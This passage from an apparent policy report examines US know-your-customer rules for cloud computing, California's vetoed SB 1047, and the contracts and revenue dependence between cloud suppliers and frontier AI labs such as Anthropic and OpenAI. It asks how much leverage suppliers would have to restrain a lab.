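The rule began as a measure against hacking. On 19 January 2021, President Trump signed Executive Order 13984, the White House's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2021). Foreign hackers were renting American servers, attacking from them, and moving to new ones before investigators could get the records. Some rented through foreign resellers, which made them even harder to trace. The order required the Commerce Department to propose rules making suppliers of infrastructure as a service verify the identity of foreign customers, and to give itself the power to restrict foreigners who abused the servers.

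Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, extended the know-your-customer rules to AI. Suppliers of rented computing power would have to report when a foreign person used their machines to train a large model that could help with cyberattacks, and make sure that their foreign resellers also checked customers' identities.

These duties rest on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which the White House's *Letters to the Speaker of the House and President of the Senate* (2023) cites for the second order. The act gives a president wide control over dealings with foreigners during a declared emergency, in this case one President Obama declared in 2015 over cyberattacks. The threat has to come wholly or largely from abroad, so an American company training a dangerous model in Oregon doesn't qualify. Requiring suppliers to check on American labs would have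 taken another law, so the limit to foreigners probably reflects the power officials were using more than where they thought the danger lay.

### What the 2024 proposal asked of suppliers

Order 13984 gave Commerce 180 days to propose a rule, but the department took three years. The Bureau of Industry and Security's proposal of 29 January 2024, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), combined the requirements of both orders.

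Every American supplier would have to write and run a customer identification programme. For a foreign customer, the supplier would collect a name, address, source of payment, email address and phone number, and log the IP addresses the customer used to manage its account. It would do the same for the customer's beneficial owners, meaning any individual who owned at least 25% of the customer or substantially controlled it. It would then verify these identities, keep the records for two years after the account closed or was last used, and certify to Commerce each year that the programme was up to date.

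Foreign resellers would have to run equivalent programmes. A supplier that knew a reseller had failed to fix its shortcomings would have to drop the reseller within 30 days.

Commerce could also prohibit accounts, or attach conditions to them, if a foreign person had a pattern of using American servers for cyberattacks or renting them to people who did, or if a foreign country had a significant number of such people. A restriction would last up to a year, and Commerce could extend it.

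The training reports were the newest part of the proposal. A supplier would have 15 days to report a deal with a foreign person that could lead to the training of a large model with potential uses in cyberattacks. The proposal counted wilful ignorance as knowledge, so a supplier could not avoid reporting by declining to look. Suppliers would also have to describe to Commerce the tools they used to detect such training. A supplier that built those tools to monitor foreign customers could presumably have used them on American ones too, but nothing would have required it to.

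### A French lab and a San Francisco lab

Suppose a lab incorporated in France and a lab incorporated in California each ask to rent 70,000 H100s from the same American supplier for 90 days. At the speed and utilisation used earlier, each lab could train a model with about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations. Commerce left the definition of a reportable model to later technical rules, but Order 14110 had used 10²⁶ operations as a provisional threshold, so this example assumes both models would count.

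| Supplier's duty | French lab | San Francisco lab |
|---|---|---|
| Find out who the customer and its owners are | Yes | Yes, to establish that they are American |
| Keep identity records for two years | Yes | No |
| Report the training run within 15 days | Yes | No |
| Answer Commerce's follow-up questions about the run | Yes | No |
| Restrict or end service if Commerce orders it | Yes | Commerce could not order it |

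Signing the French lab's contract would start the 15-day reporting period, so Commerce might learn of the run before it began. The report would give the estimated number of operations, the expected start and end dates and the type of chip. It would also describe how the lab protected its model weights and any thefts or other serious security breaches in the previous four years.

The French lab could then train its model, since the supplier had to report the run but did not need permission for it. However alarming the model was, Commerce could stop the run only if it had grounds to think that the lab had a pattern of involvement in cyberattacks, or that France had a significant number of people with such a pattern.

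Even then, the draft gave suppliers 180 days to carry out a restriction, and in the earlier illustration that much notice made a supplier's threat ineffective. A restriction from Commerce would be harder to escape, because it could bind every American supplier at once.

The penalties were large enough to matter to a supplier. The maximum civil fine was the greater of $250,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction. If Commerce treated one month's rent of $1.25 billion as the transaction, the fine could reach $2.5 billion, the amount the supplier in the illustration would lose by cutting off its tenant. An individual could also face up to 20 years in prison for a wilful violation.

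The proposal would have burdened the San Francisco lab much less. Once the supplier had verified that the lab and all its beneficial owners were "U.S. persons", the account would "not be subject to any other regulation in this subpart". The term covers any company organised under American law and anyone located in the United States, so a French founder living in San Francisco would count as one. The account would come back under the rule if an individual abroad held a quarter of the lab, or if the lab resold part of the capacity to a foreign company.

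In one of the proposal's examples, an American company invests in a foreign one, paying partly in credits for its own computing service, and has reason to believe that the foreign company will use the credits to train a large model. The American company would have to report that deal. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have a similar relationship with Anthropic, but because Anthropic is American, none of them would have had to report anything about its training.

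In another example, a company trains a model for a foreign client on machines it keeps in somebody else's building. The company would have to report, but the building's owner would not. The definition of infrastructure as a service included a whole set of machines reserved for one customer, but the supplier had to be providing computing, storage or networks. A landlord that provided only a site and electricity would apparently have had no duties under the rule, even if its tenant was foreign.

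### What was left by December 2026

The proposal never took effect. Comments closed in April 2024, and AGORA, a database of AI laws, still listed it as unfinished in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, based on a copy collected in March 2025. Commerce does not appear to have issued a final rule since, so the proposal has not placed a general duty on American suppliers to identify even their foreign customers.

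Trump revoked Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, which removed the instruction to collect training reports and the specific duty to make foreign resellers check identities. His own 2021 order remained in force, and a notice from the White House (2025) listed it among the steps taken under the cyberattack emergency, which he was continuing. Commerce could therefore still, in principle, finish the rules on identifying and restricting foreign customers. A president could also bring back the training reports with a new order, because the emergency powers behind them remain.

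Congress has meanwhile focused on a gap in export controls. American law restricts the sale of advanced chips to China, but a Chinese company can often rent time on the same chips in a third country. Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) explains that this has encouraged data centres in South-East Asia and the Middle East to serve customers who could not legally import the hardware. The Commerce Department does not treat cloud computing as an export, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries Remote Access* (2026).

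The Remote Access Security Act would let the Commerce Department require a licence for remote access to controlled chips. The House passed it 369 to 22 on 12 January 2026. The Senate version is narrower and covers only people and companies from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, according to the Office of Senator McCormick (2025), one of its sponsors. The think tank IAPS argues in *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* that the Senate text defines cloud services too narrowly.

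At the end of July 2026 the Senate had not yet voted on the remote-access measure, and Freshfields thought it might pass as part of the annual defence bill. In mid-October that bill still existed in two versions, one from the full House and one from a Senate committee (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). The measure had apparently not become law by early December.

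It would be a stronger tool than the 2024 proposal, because a customer that needs a licence has to wait for permission, whereas a supplier could file a training report and carry on. But it too is about foreigners. A San Francisco lab renting chips in Texas would need no licence. (Other export controls can affect an American lab, as Anthropic discovered in June 2026 when Commerce used them against its models.)

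A second bill, the Cloud Security Act, would require much less of suppliers. Two House members introduced it in June 2026, and it would let suppliers voluntarily tell Commerce about suspected misuse by foreign adversaries, according to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). Its sponsors would have had less reason to propose this if suppliers were already filing compulsory reports.

### Duties that would have reached American labs

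Order 14110 did impose some duties on American companies, under a different law, the Defense Production Act. Companies developing the largest models had to tell the government about their training runs, their security and the results of their safety tests. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a very large computing cluster had to report its location and computing power. The threshold was a theoretical 10²⁰ operations per second in a single data centre, which takes roughly 100,000 to 160,000 H100s, depending on the assumed chip speed. Colossus 1 would have exceeded that threshold.

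Unlike a know-your-customer rule, these duties required the lab to report its own training directly, whether it rented or owned its machines. The owner of a cluster had to report the hardware but did not have to name the tenant. A lab that left the cloud and bought its own data centre would have had to report more, because it would have been both owner and developer. In September 2024 Commerce proposed making the reports quarterly, but the revocation of the order removed the basis for that plan too.

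Egan and Heim's scheme involved the supplier and would have required the San Francisco lab to pass the same checks as the French one or lose access. A well-known lab would presumably have passed. A poor safety record was not a ground for closing an account, though a government could have added it later.

California came closest to putting something like this into law when its legislature passed SB 1047, a bill on the safety of the largest AI models, in August 2024. One section covered operators of computing clusters, using the same threshold of 10²⁰ operations per second. It applied whenever a customer of any nationality used enough compute to train a model covered by the bill, which at first meant one that took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million to train.

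The operator would have had to do the following:

- obtain the customer's identity, payment details and business purpose
- assess whether the customer intended to train a covered model
- check this information again before each later use on that scale
- log the internet addresses from which the customer managed its account
- keep records for seven years and show them to the state's attorney general on request
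- be able to shut down promptly all the resources a customer was using to train or run its models.

The last of these required the operator to be able to shut everything down, but the section did not specify any occasion on which it had to do so. A cloud company can already close an account, so the duty would have mattered most for unusual arrangements, such as a site whose single tenant ran most of the equipment itself. A full shutdown is also the only remedy a supplier can reliably apply to a worrying model.

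Operators faced small fines of up to $50,000 for a first violation and at most $10 million for a related series of violations, which is less than a day's rent in the earlier illustration. The bill put heavier duties on the labs, including a requirement that they be able to shut down their own models, and those duties would have applied even to a lab that owned its data centre.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected mainly that it singled out the largest and most expensive models and might give the public a false sense of security. California's later law on frontier AI, SB 53 of 2025, places safety duties on developers but does not revive the vetoed bill's duties for cluster operators.

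### Objections and replies

Most of the objections to the federal rule date from 2021, when Commerce asked for early comments on the first order and received 21. AI training was not yet part of the plan. Some commenters doubted that the rule would work, since experienced hackers know how to get around identity checks. That is a serious problem when the customer needs only a few servers and a stolen credit card, but it hardly applies to a frontier lab, whose identity is rarely in doubt.

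To identify foreign customers, a supplier has to ask every applicant for information, including Americans, and commenters worried that this could conflict with European and Californian privacy law. Commerce responded by leaving out national identity numbers, which Order 13984 had listed, and by restricting the records to staff who needed them. It also asked whether suppliers should have to delete the data of customers who turned out to be American.

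If the training reports had covered American customers, Anthropic might have had to give commercially sensitive information to Amazon, which sells competing AI, including when its next large training run would start and whether anyone had stolen its model weights. Reporting these details directly to the government, as Order 14110 required American developers to do, avoids that problem. The supplier could still send its usage records separately, so officials could compare the two.

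Commerce estimated that the rule would cost the whole industry between about $270,000 and $172 million a year. The range is wide because Commerce did not know how many resellers the rule would affect, and its estimate of the number of companies ranged from 25 to 1,837. Each company that complied would spend roughly $14,000 to $93,000 a year. The upper figure looks low for the largest suppliers, because it assumes only 1,000 new accounts a year for each company. At Commerce's rate of $39 an account, a supplier that opened a million relevant accounts would spend $39 million. Suppliers with good security practices could apply for an exemption from the identity checks, but not from the training reports.

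A rule aimed only at frontier labs would avoid nearly all of this expense. There are very few such customers, and Commerce expected a training report to take about 20 minutes. Even if it took a hundred times longer, the cost would be trivial compared with a contract worth billions.

Commenters also warned that foreign customers would switch to suppliers outside the United States. Commerce replied that it would weigh the competitive harm to American suppliers before imposing any restriction, and it excluded American suppliers' foreign subsidiaries from the definition of an American supplier. That exclusion may have opened a gap, since a foreign lab could perhaps have rented from a subsidiary abroad. The threat to leave is more believable from a small customer than from a frontier lab, because few companies outside the United States have enough chips to serve a frontier lab. If a rule also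 covered American labs, they would face the same shortage, and renting abroad would not exempt them from a rule that applied to the labs themselves, as Order 14110's duty to report training did.

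## What the contracts let each side do

No American law obliges a supplier to restrain a lab, so a supplier that wanted to would have to rely on its contract. A cloud company's standard terms give it broad discretion to do so. But frontier labs negotiate their own terms, and the publicly known ones mostly cover what the labs must pay.

### The terms an ordinary customer accepts

A start-up that rents fifty chips from Amazon accepts Amazon's standard customer agreement and its acceptable use policy, which lists forbidden uses. Amazon can suspend the account as soon as it gives notice if it decides that the start-up has broken the agreement, or that its activity is a security risk or could expose Amazon or anyone else to legal claims. The start-up still owes any fees it runs up during the suspension. Amazon can also end the agreement without giving a reason, on 30 days' notice. Under Google's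 standard terms, a customer who breaks the acceptable use policy normally has 24 hours to fix the problem before Google suspends service.

The policies deal mainly with spam, fraud, hacking, child abuse material and incitement to violence. They do not list releasing a model that nobody can control, and doing so might not be illegal. A supplier could still argue that the release might expose it to legal claims, or it could give its 30 days' notice. A cloud company therefore nearly always has the right to act against a small customer, although customers sometimes dispute how it used that right, as the social network Parler did after Amazon suspended it in 2021.

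Large customers usually negotiate a contract that replaces some standard clauses and keeps others. A frontier lab may therefore have agreed to the same acceptable use policy as the start-up. It may also have insisted on long notice before any suspension, a chance to fix the breach first, or no suspension at all.

### Anthropic's contracts with Amazon, Google and Microsoft

Anthropic described its largest compute contracts in the prospectus it filed in October 2026 and amended in November. It must pay Amazon, Google and Microsoft minimum sums "regardless of actual usage", according to the October version, quoted in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026). *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that the minimums came to about $276 billion in the first November amendment.

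| Supplier | Contract runs until | When Anthropic can leave | When the supplier can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | April 2036 | If Amazon seriously breaches the contract and doesn't fix it | None reported |
| Google | July 2033 | If Google does the same | None reported |
| Microsoft | June 2033 | If Microsoft does the same, or for blocks of capacity it hasn't delivered | None reported |
| SpaceX | 2029 | On 90 days' notice, from early 2027 | On 90 days' notice, from early 2027 |

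The Amazon and Google contracts include a true-up, a payment for any shortfall below a minimum spend. If Anthropic had spent only $80 billion of its $110 billion minimum with Amazon by April 2036, it would owe Amazon roughly the other $30 billion, subject to some adjustments. Kahn points out that many of Anthropic's own customers can reduce their use or leave with little or no notice, so if a supplier interrupted Anthropic's service, the lab could lose customers permanently while still owing its other suppliers their minimums.

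Zinner, Sean and AIStockWire all describe how Anthropic can get out of these contracts, but none mentions a right for Amazon, Google or Microsoft to suspend Anthropic over its conduct. This omission is only weak evidence that no such right exists, because they were writing for investors, who care more about whether the money is safe.

The cloud contracts would show what each side can do, but Anthropic doesn't appear to have published them. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) goes through the 33 documents that Anthropic attached to its October filing. They include financing agreements with Amazon, Broadcom and Google, a chip lease and two office leases, but Rijo lists no contract for cloud services. Anthropic also blacked out large parts of the commercial agreements it did publish, as the rules allow for confidential details that are not material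 to investors.

Any right to suspend service would matter a great deal to a supplier, because the cost of a cutoff depends on which company has broken the contract. If Anthropic had broken it, Amazon could probably stop serving Anthropic and still claim some of the money. Otherwise, the cutoff itself would presumably be Amazon's breach, and unless Amazon restored service, Anthropic could end its obligation to pay whatever remained of its $110 billion minimum. Amazon would lose far more that way than from the two months of empty machines in the earlier illustration. A supplier that only suspected a lab of recklessness would therefore have to be very sure of its legal position before cutting off service.

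Much less is known about OpenAI, which has made no public filing. AIStockWire compiled OpenAI's contracts from announcements and suppliers' filings, and found that for most of the contracts by value, these sources do not show whether either side can cancel. The exceptions are the contracts with CoreWeave and the chip company Cerebras, both of which OpenAI can partly cancel.

### Rights that come with an investment

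A supplier that has invested in a lab may have rights that an ordinary landlord lacks. In January 2025 the staff of the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, published a study of three partnerships: Microsoft's with OpenAI, Amazon's with Anthropic and Google's with Anthropic. The Commission had used its legal powers to demand information from the companies. Its staff found that the cloud companies had, to varying degrees, obtained:

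- shares in the lab and, in some cases, part of its revenue
- rights to be consulted on certain decisions, to control some of them, or to be the lab's exclusive partner in some respect
- a promise that the lab would spend much of the investment on the investor's own cloud
- access to the lab's technology and to sensitive information about its business.

The staff worried that the partnerships could harm competition by making it expensive for a lab to change suppliers and by leaving other developers short of chips and engineers. Someone who wants suppliers to restrain labs might see the expense of switching as an advantage, since a lab that can't easily leave depends more on its supplier.

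The rights to be consulted and to control decisions come closest to the leverage that people assume when they worry about labs supplying their own computing power. A supplier with such a right could object to a plan early, without threatening to turn anything off. But the study described these rights only in general terms and did not show a supplier using one to make a lab safer. The terms have also changed since 2025, and Microsoft and OpenAI have rewritten theirs.

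Anthropic's filing is more recent and shows what its investors can withhold. Google has agreed to provide up to $20 billion more on request until December 2030, Zinner reports, but it can defer the part that depends on Anthropic meeting revenue targets. Amazon has offered up to $15 billion more, in $5 billion steps, as Anthropic reaches milestones for computing capacity. The agreements cap Google's stake at 14.99% and Amazon's at 12%, though each company can waive its own cap.

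These conditions give the suppliers some influence, but a revenue condition can only discourage a lab from delaying a release. A lab that held back a new model for six months of safety testing would earn less in the meantime and might miss a revenue target that Google's money depends on. The danger may be small, since Anthropic told investors it had exceeded the targets so far, though Rijo notes that the targets are among the details Anthropic blacked out.

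Broadcom's agreement contains a milder penalty than a cutoff. The company has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of notes, a form of debt, instead of cash rent for the chips it leases to Anthropic. According to Rijo, the notes normally carry 9% annual interest, but those issued during a "Breach Period" carry 13%. A supplier could in theory attach a similar penalty to a safety promise. This would let it punish a lab without shutting down every model the lab runs, and it would gain income instead of losing rent.

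### The SpaceX lease

SpaceX is the only one of Anthropic's large suppliers with a publicly known right to end its contract. Its chief executive has tied that right to the safety of Anthropic's AI.

Anthropic announced the deal on 6 May 2026 without disclosing its price, length or termination terms. Musk then wrote on X that he had spent time with Anthropic's senior staff the week before and was impressed by their work to make its model, Claude, good for humanity. He compared the lease to SpaceX launching satellites for competitors on fair terms. He also said that SpaceX kept the right to "reclaim the compute" if Anthropic's AI harmed humanity, in a post that Willison (2026) reproduces in *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*.

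It is doubtful whether the contract contains such a right. Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk called Anthropic 'evil' 3 months ago*, notes that the press release did not mention the right and that nobody outside the deal could tell whether the contract did. Musk did not define harm to humanity or name anyone to judge it, and Willison presumed that Musk would decide. Taken literally, the post covers only what Anthropic's AI does, so SpaceX could not use the right to stop Anthropic from training a dangerous model or preparing to release one until the model had done something harmful.

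Gene Munster, an investor Roytburg interviewed, thought the wording mattered less than Musk's habit of changing his mind. Munster thought there was an 80% chance that the deal would still exist in two years.

Two weeks after the announcement, SpaceX's prospectus disclosed that either side could also end the contract on 90 days' notice, the term used in the earlier illustration. The passage Willison quotes sets no conditions on this exit, about harm or anything else. Cape Fear Advisors report that under the final version of 12 June, neither side could give notice during the first three months, so the earliest possible exit was early November.

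The clause about harm to humanity adds little to SpaceX's right to leave without giving a reason. It would presumably let SpaceX take the machines back at once instead of waiting 90 days, and it would apply during the initial period, when neither side could give notice. It therefore matters mostly in an emergency. In a slower disagreement, such as one over a release planned for the following spring, SpaceX could use the ordinary exit.

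On 28 May Musk wrote that SpaceX had asked for the short term. He explained in a later post, quoted in Stocktwits' *Elon Musk Says Anthropic-SpaceX Deal Is Short-Term*, that "we might need the compute back at some point". He also promised not to leave Anthropic hanging and to provide a "reasonable off-ramp", according to *How long is Anthropic's lease with SpaceX?* (2026). That promise would reassure Anthropic, but it also weakens any threat by SpaceX to end the lease.

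SpaceX's lawyers made leaving sound even easier. The staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American share offerings, had asked whether SpaceX should publish its agreements with Anthropic. On 1 June the lawyers replied that it did not have to, because its business did not substantially depend on them. If the agreements ended, they wrote, the capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers", and either side could leave "without adverse contractual consequences". The lawyers had an obvious reason to play down SpaceX's dependence on Anthropic. But if they were right, SpaceX could have ended the agreements in the summer of 2026 at a modest cost. Nobody can show the same for Amazon, Google or Microsoft.

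The October terms, which expanded and amended the agreements between Anthropic and SpaceX, postponed that right. Neither side can give notice until January 2027 on one agreement and March 2027 on the other. Cape Fear Advisors calculates that the earliest exits are in early April and at the end of May 2027.

If SpaceX had concluded at the start of December 2026 that Anthropic was about to do something reckless, the published terms would have required it to keep supplying Anthropic for about four more months under the first agreement and six under the second. If Anthropic needed six months to replace the capacity, as in the earlier illustration, it would have been without the first agreement's chips for about two months and had no gap under the second. SpaceX could have cut off supply sooner only by breaking the contract or by using the right Musk described in May, if that right exists.

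The lease might give SpaceX more leverage from January, though probably over the rent. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares the date when notice becomes possible with Anthropic's plans to replace its expensive short-term compute with cheaper long-term supply. Much of that supply can be cancelled or depends on conditions such as other companies raising money, finding sites or getting permits, and Anthropic expects to make nearly all of the payments for it after September 2027. For some months, SpaceX could therefore threaten to end the lease before Anthropic had replacement capacity, and ask for a higher rent. Musk raised that possibility in June, when he wrote that the parties might renew the deal at a lower, equal or higher price.

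Anthropic may be the one to leave its contract with SpaceX. Cape Fear Advisors assume that it would drop SpaceX before any other supplier, because the SpaceX contract has the highest average monthly cost of those named and is the easiest to end. In November, reports suggested that Anthropic might stop renting after the middle of 2027. According to *马斯克回应Anthropic或不续租SpaceX算力* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, Musk replied that SpaceX would gladly take the capacity back but that he expected the opposite to happen. He might well have said the same whether he hoped to raise the price or worried about losing a customer.

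### Customers that limit what a supplier can do

Large customers can also use contracts to restrict their suppliers. Cerebras makes unusually large AI chips and sells computing services that run on them. In December 2025 it signed a long-term supply agreement with OpenAI that bars it from selling certain products and services to "certain named competitors", according to the *Risk Factors* section of its prospectus (Cerebras, 2026). The section does not name them, but other frontier labs are the obvious candidates. Cerebras's preliminary agreement with Amazon's cloud business, signed in March 2026, also contains exclusivity terms.

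Exclusivity makes Cerebras more dependent on OpenAI, since it has fewer other customers to turn to if the two have a dispute. It also gives slightly more leverage to any company that supplies one of the named competitors, because a competitor that was cut off would have one fewer source of replacement chips.

OpenAI has other ways to put pressure on Cerebras. It can end some or all of the agreement if Cerebras delivers capacity late or its service falls too far below the agreed standard. It has also lent Cerebras $1 billion, nearly twice the company's 2025 revenue. If the agreement ends for any reason except a serious breach that OpenAI has failed to fix, Cerebras may have to repay the loan immediately, with interest. OpenAI can also take control of the loan money still in the bank. If Cerebras refused to serve OpenAI on safety grounds, it would therefore risk having to repay the loan unless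 the unsafe conduct counted as such a breach. If it did not, Cerebras would be in serious financial trouble long before OpenAI, which has several larger suppliers.

The clearest reported example of a customer removing a supplier's right to suspend service is the Israeli government's Project Nimbus contract. In 2021 Israel chose Google and Amazon to provide cloud services to its ministries and other public bodies under the contract, which is worth about $1.2 billion. An Israeli finance ministry lawyer said at the time that the terms would prevent the companies from shutting down services in response to a boycott. In October 2025 the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported, partly from leaked ministry documents, that the contract forbids the companies from suspending or restricting Israel's access, even if Israel's use breaks their terms of service, and that they would face financial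 penalties and legal action if they did.

Google has said publicly that the ministries agree to follow its terms of service and acceptable use policy. Both statements could be true, because a customer can promise to obey a policy under a contract that takes away the supplier's usual penalty for breaking it. The supplier is then left with complaints and lawsuits. A frontier lab could ask for the same protection, and would have a good commercial reason to, because its own customers expect uninterrupted service.

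## How much the suppliers depend on the labs

Even a supplier with a clear right to stop serving a lab would lose revenue by using it. Anthropic alone provided about a third of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, and a sceptic can reasonably ask whether any company would give up that much on safety grounds. SpaceX is an extreme case among the large suppliers, though. Amazon, Google and Microsoft earn most of their money from other business, while some young data centre developers depend almost entirely on one or two very large contracts.

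### Revenue, backlog and capital

The simplest measure of a supplier's dependence is one customer's share of its quarterly or annual revenue. American accounting rules require a company to disclose any customer that accounts for 10% or more of revenue, but the company can withhold the name. CoreWeave labels its largest customers A to D and warns that a letter may stand for a different company from one period to the next (Sean, 2026, *Customer Concentration, Explained*).

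A lab's share of a supplier's revenue can differ from its share of the supplier's profit. A supplier that loses a tenant also stops paying for the tenant's electricity, so losing 11% of revenue could mean losing more or less than 11% of profit. The share also depends on which revenue is counted. OpenAI brought in about 11% of Microsoft's total revenue in the September 2026 quarter, but an analysis reported by Corden (2026), in *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI*, put its share of Microsoft's AI revenue at around 70%. Both figures could be right, but the larger one is a greater concern for Microsoft's AI business.

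Backlog is contracted revenue that a supplier has not yet earned. A lab that has signed for ten years of computing can dominate a supplier's backlog while paying little today, so backlog shows dependence that revenue share misses. But the total doesn't show when the money is due. Oracle's backlog stood at $664 billion at the end of August 2026, and Oracle expected only 13% of it to become revenue over the following year, according to Mark (2026), in *Oracle booked $664 billion in future business*. That is about $86 billion, still more than the $67.4 billion Oracle took in during its last fiscal year. Backlog also includes contracts for data centres that nobody has built yet. A supplier that drops a lab before building for it loses the future business but isn't left with a data centre to pay for.

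The capital a supplier has spent on capacity for one lab is the closest measure of the kind of dependence the hold-up literature studies, because the money is already spent and the value of what it bought depends on who else can use the site. But suppliers seldom break this spending down by customer, and the gross amount overstates the loss wherever another tenant could use the same chips. It can also be unclear whose capital is at risk. According to Aesop Academy (2026), an educational site, most of Oracle's backlog consists of large AI contracts in which the customer either paid for the chips in advance or supplied them. That arrangement reduces what Oracle has to borrow, but if a lab owned the chips and took them when it left, Oracle would still have the powered building but no chips to run in it.

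### What each supplier stands to lose

The revenue shares below are for July to September 2026. The commitments run for years, and the backlog shares for Microsoft and Oracle are estimates.

| Supplier and customer | Share of supplier's revenue | Sum committed and share of backlog |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, from OpenAI | About 11% ($10bn) | $250bn promised in 2025, roughly 40% of the backlog at the end of that year |
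| Microsoft, from Anthropic | Under 2% if spending is even | At least $44.9bn, about 7% |
| Amazon, from Anthropic | No figure | At least $110.0bn, about 19% of the cloud backlog |
| Google, from Anthropic | No figure | At least $121.3bn, share unknown |
| Oracle, from OpenAI | No figure | About $300bn reported in 2025, perhaps 45% |
| SpaceX, from Anthropic | 34.5% | Up to $120.5bn by 2029, but cancellable from 2027 |
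| CoreWeave, from its two largest customers | 30% and 24% | No figure |

Microsoft earned $24.1 billion from OpenAI in the fiscal year that ended in June 2026, and OpenAI still owed it $6 billion, according to CentrumXP's *Microsoft wyjawia, ile zarobił na partnerstwie z OpenAI*, a Polish summary of the annual report. The $24.1 billion includes Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue as well as rent for computing. It averages about $6 billion a quarter, compared with $10 billion in the next quarter. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) notes that Microsoft made more from OpenAI in that quarter than from either Xbox or search and advertising.

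OpenAI's share of Microsoft's backlog is much larger than its share of revenue. In October 2025 OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Microsoft's backlog from business customers was $392 billion at the end of September 2025, according to VectorShift, an AI software company that summarises earnings reports. Three months later, Microsoft reported $625 billion. The jump suggests that OpenAI's promise was added to the backlog in that quarter. If all of it was, it made up 40% of the total, and any earlier OpenAI contracts would raise the share. By September 2026 the backlog had grown to $677 billion, according to AlphaSense's *Microsoft Corp Earnings*.

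Microsoft depends far less on Anthropic than on OpenAI. Sean calculates that Anthropic's minimum payments, spread evenly over each contract, come to about $6.7 billion a year for Microsoft, which takes in more than $90 billion a quarter. By the same method, he puts the payments at about $11.0 billion a year for Amazon and $16.5 billion for Google. Google has the most at stake of the three, and Anthropic expects to buy another $125 billion to $150 billion of computing on Google's own chips between 2028 and 2031.

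These minimums are less than a third of Anthropic's total commitments for compute and infrastructure, which had reached $895.4 billion by November 2026. Of that total, $69.8 billion fell due within a year. In late October, a week before the $895.4 billion figure appeared, Kahn had put the total at up to $750 billion including leased chips, or at least $475 billion for cloud computing alone.

Outsiders have to estimate OpenAI's share of Oracle's backlog. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that OpenAI had agreed to buy about $300 billion of computing from Oracle over roughly five years. If that sum has not changed and Oracle has delivered little of it, OpenAI accounts for about 45% of Oracle's $664 billion backlog. At least by this measure, Oracle depends on OpenAI more than any of the three largest clouds depends on Anthropic, and Oracle is a much smaller company.

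SpaceX disclosed in its accounts that an unnamed "Customer B" provided 34.5% of its third-quarter revenue, and a source told Bloomberg that the customer was Anthropic, according to *Anthropic is SpaceX's biggest customer, bringing in a third of revenue* (Stanciuc, 2026). *SpaceX“神秘大客户”揭晓* (黄, 2026) reports that the next largest customer provided 16.6%, and that SpaceX's AI division had revenue of $7.56 billion, about 52% of the company's total. Those figures imply that Anthropic paid SpaceX about $5.0 billion, the same amount it told investors it had spent on short-term compute that quarter.

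SpaceX does not report its compute rental income separately. Its accounts combine that income with the AI division's sales of the chatbot Grok and the programming tool Cursor, in a line that came to $7.02 billion, so compute rental provided somewhere between 35% and 48% of SpaceX's revenue. *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026) puts the share at more than half, which seems too high. The share may well rise, since Anthropic's rent goes up to about $3.1 billion a month in December, nearly double its third-quarter average.

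Some newer companies depend on the labs far more than SpaceX does. The data centre company Nscale had revenue of $33.0 million in 2025 and has since signed agreements under which Anthropic could pay it up to $44.6 billion. SB Energy, OpenAI's landlord in Ohio, reports a backlog of about $439 billion, more than 2,000 times its 2025 revenue of $213.5 million. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) took both sets of figures from documents the companies had filed before selling shares to the public. SB Energy expects to earn only about $1 billion of its backlog within two years, and in its filing it describes the total as "a hypothetical estimate".

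### What happened to share prices on 8 October

Investors appear to think that the suppliers depend on the labs. On 8 October 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had told investors its annualised revenue was approaching $50 billion, below the figures of around $70 billion that had been circulating. CoreWeave's shares fell 8% that day, Oracle's 5.5%, Intel's 5.3% and Nvidia's 2.9%, while the Nasdaq index fell 1.25%, according to Wheatley (2026), in *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower*.

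The two revenue figures differed because the higher one included sales made through OpenAI's partners, to make it comparable with Anthropic's, and the lower one did not. The report did not say that OpenAI had lost any customers. Cape Fear Advisors searched everything that seven of the affected companies filed on 8 and 9 October and found no mention of OpenAI. If the report did cause the falls, investors were nervous enough about these suppliers to sell their shares because of a difference in how revenue was counted.

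An Oracle executive considering cutting off OpenAI would have to take that nervousness into account. A cutoff would be much worse news for Oracle than a revised estimate of another company's revenue, and Oracle's share price would probably fall by more than 5.5%.

The episode is weak evidence for anything more precise, because other things were happening at the same time. The market had opened lower before the report came out. Moadel (2026), writing that afternoon in *CoreWeave Sinks 7% as Financed AI Buildout Names Sell Off*, blamed borrowing costs. He noted that the selling was concentrated in companies that had borrowed heavily to build AI data centres, while a fund of cloud computing shares was down less than 1%. AI companies had other bad news that week. 鲍, in *相差200亿！OpenAI营收被爆巨大预期差*, mentions that a research firm valued Anthropic at only $150 billion and that OpenAI postponed a model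 called GPT-6.1 Astra because it had not met the company's internal safety standards.

The falls in share price also didn't match how much each company depends on OpenAI. Intel, a chipmaker that is not one of OpenAI's main suppliers, fell almost as far as Oracle. The report also raised doubts about whether OpenAI could pay its bills. That is a different problem from a supplier turning away a customer that can pay, since the supplier then gets back machines that other companies may still want.

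The postponed model suggests that suppliers may not encourage caution. If a supplier's shares fall when a lab looks likely to earn less, the supplier's shareholders have a reason to dislike any delay for safety testing.

### How suppliers compete for a lab's business

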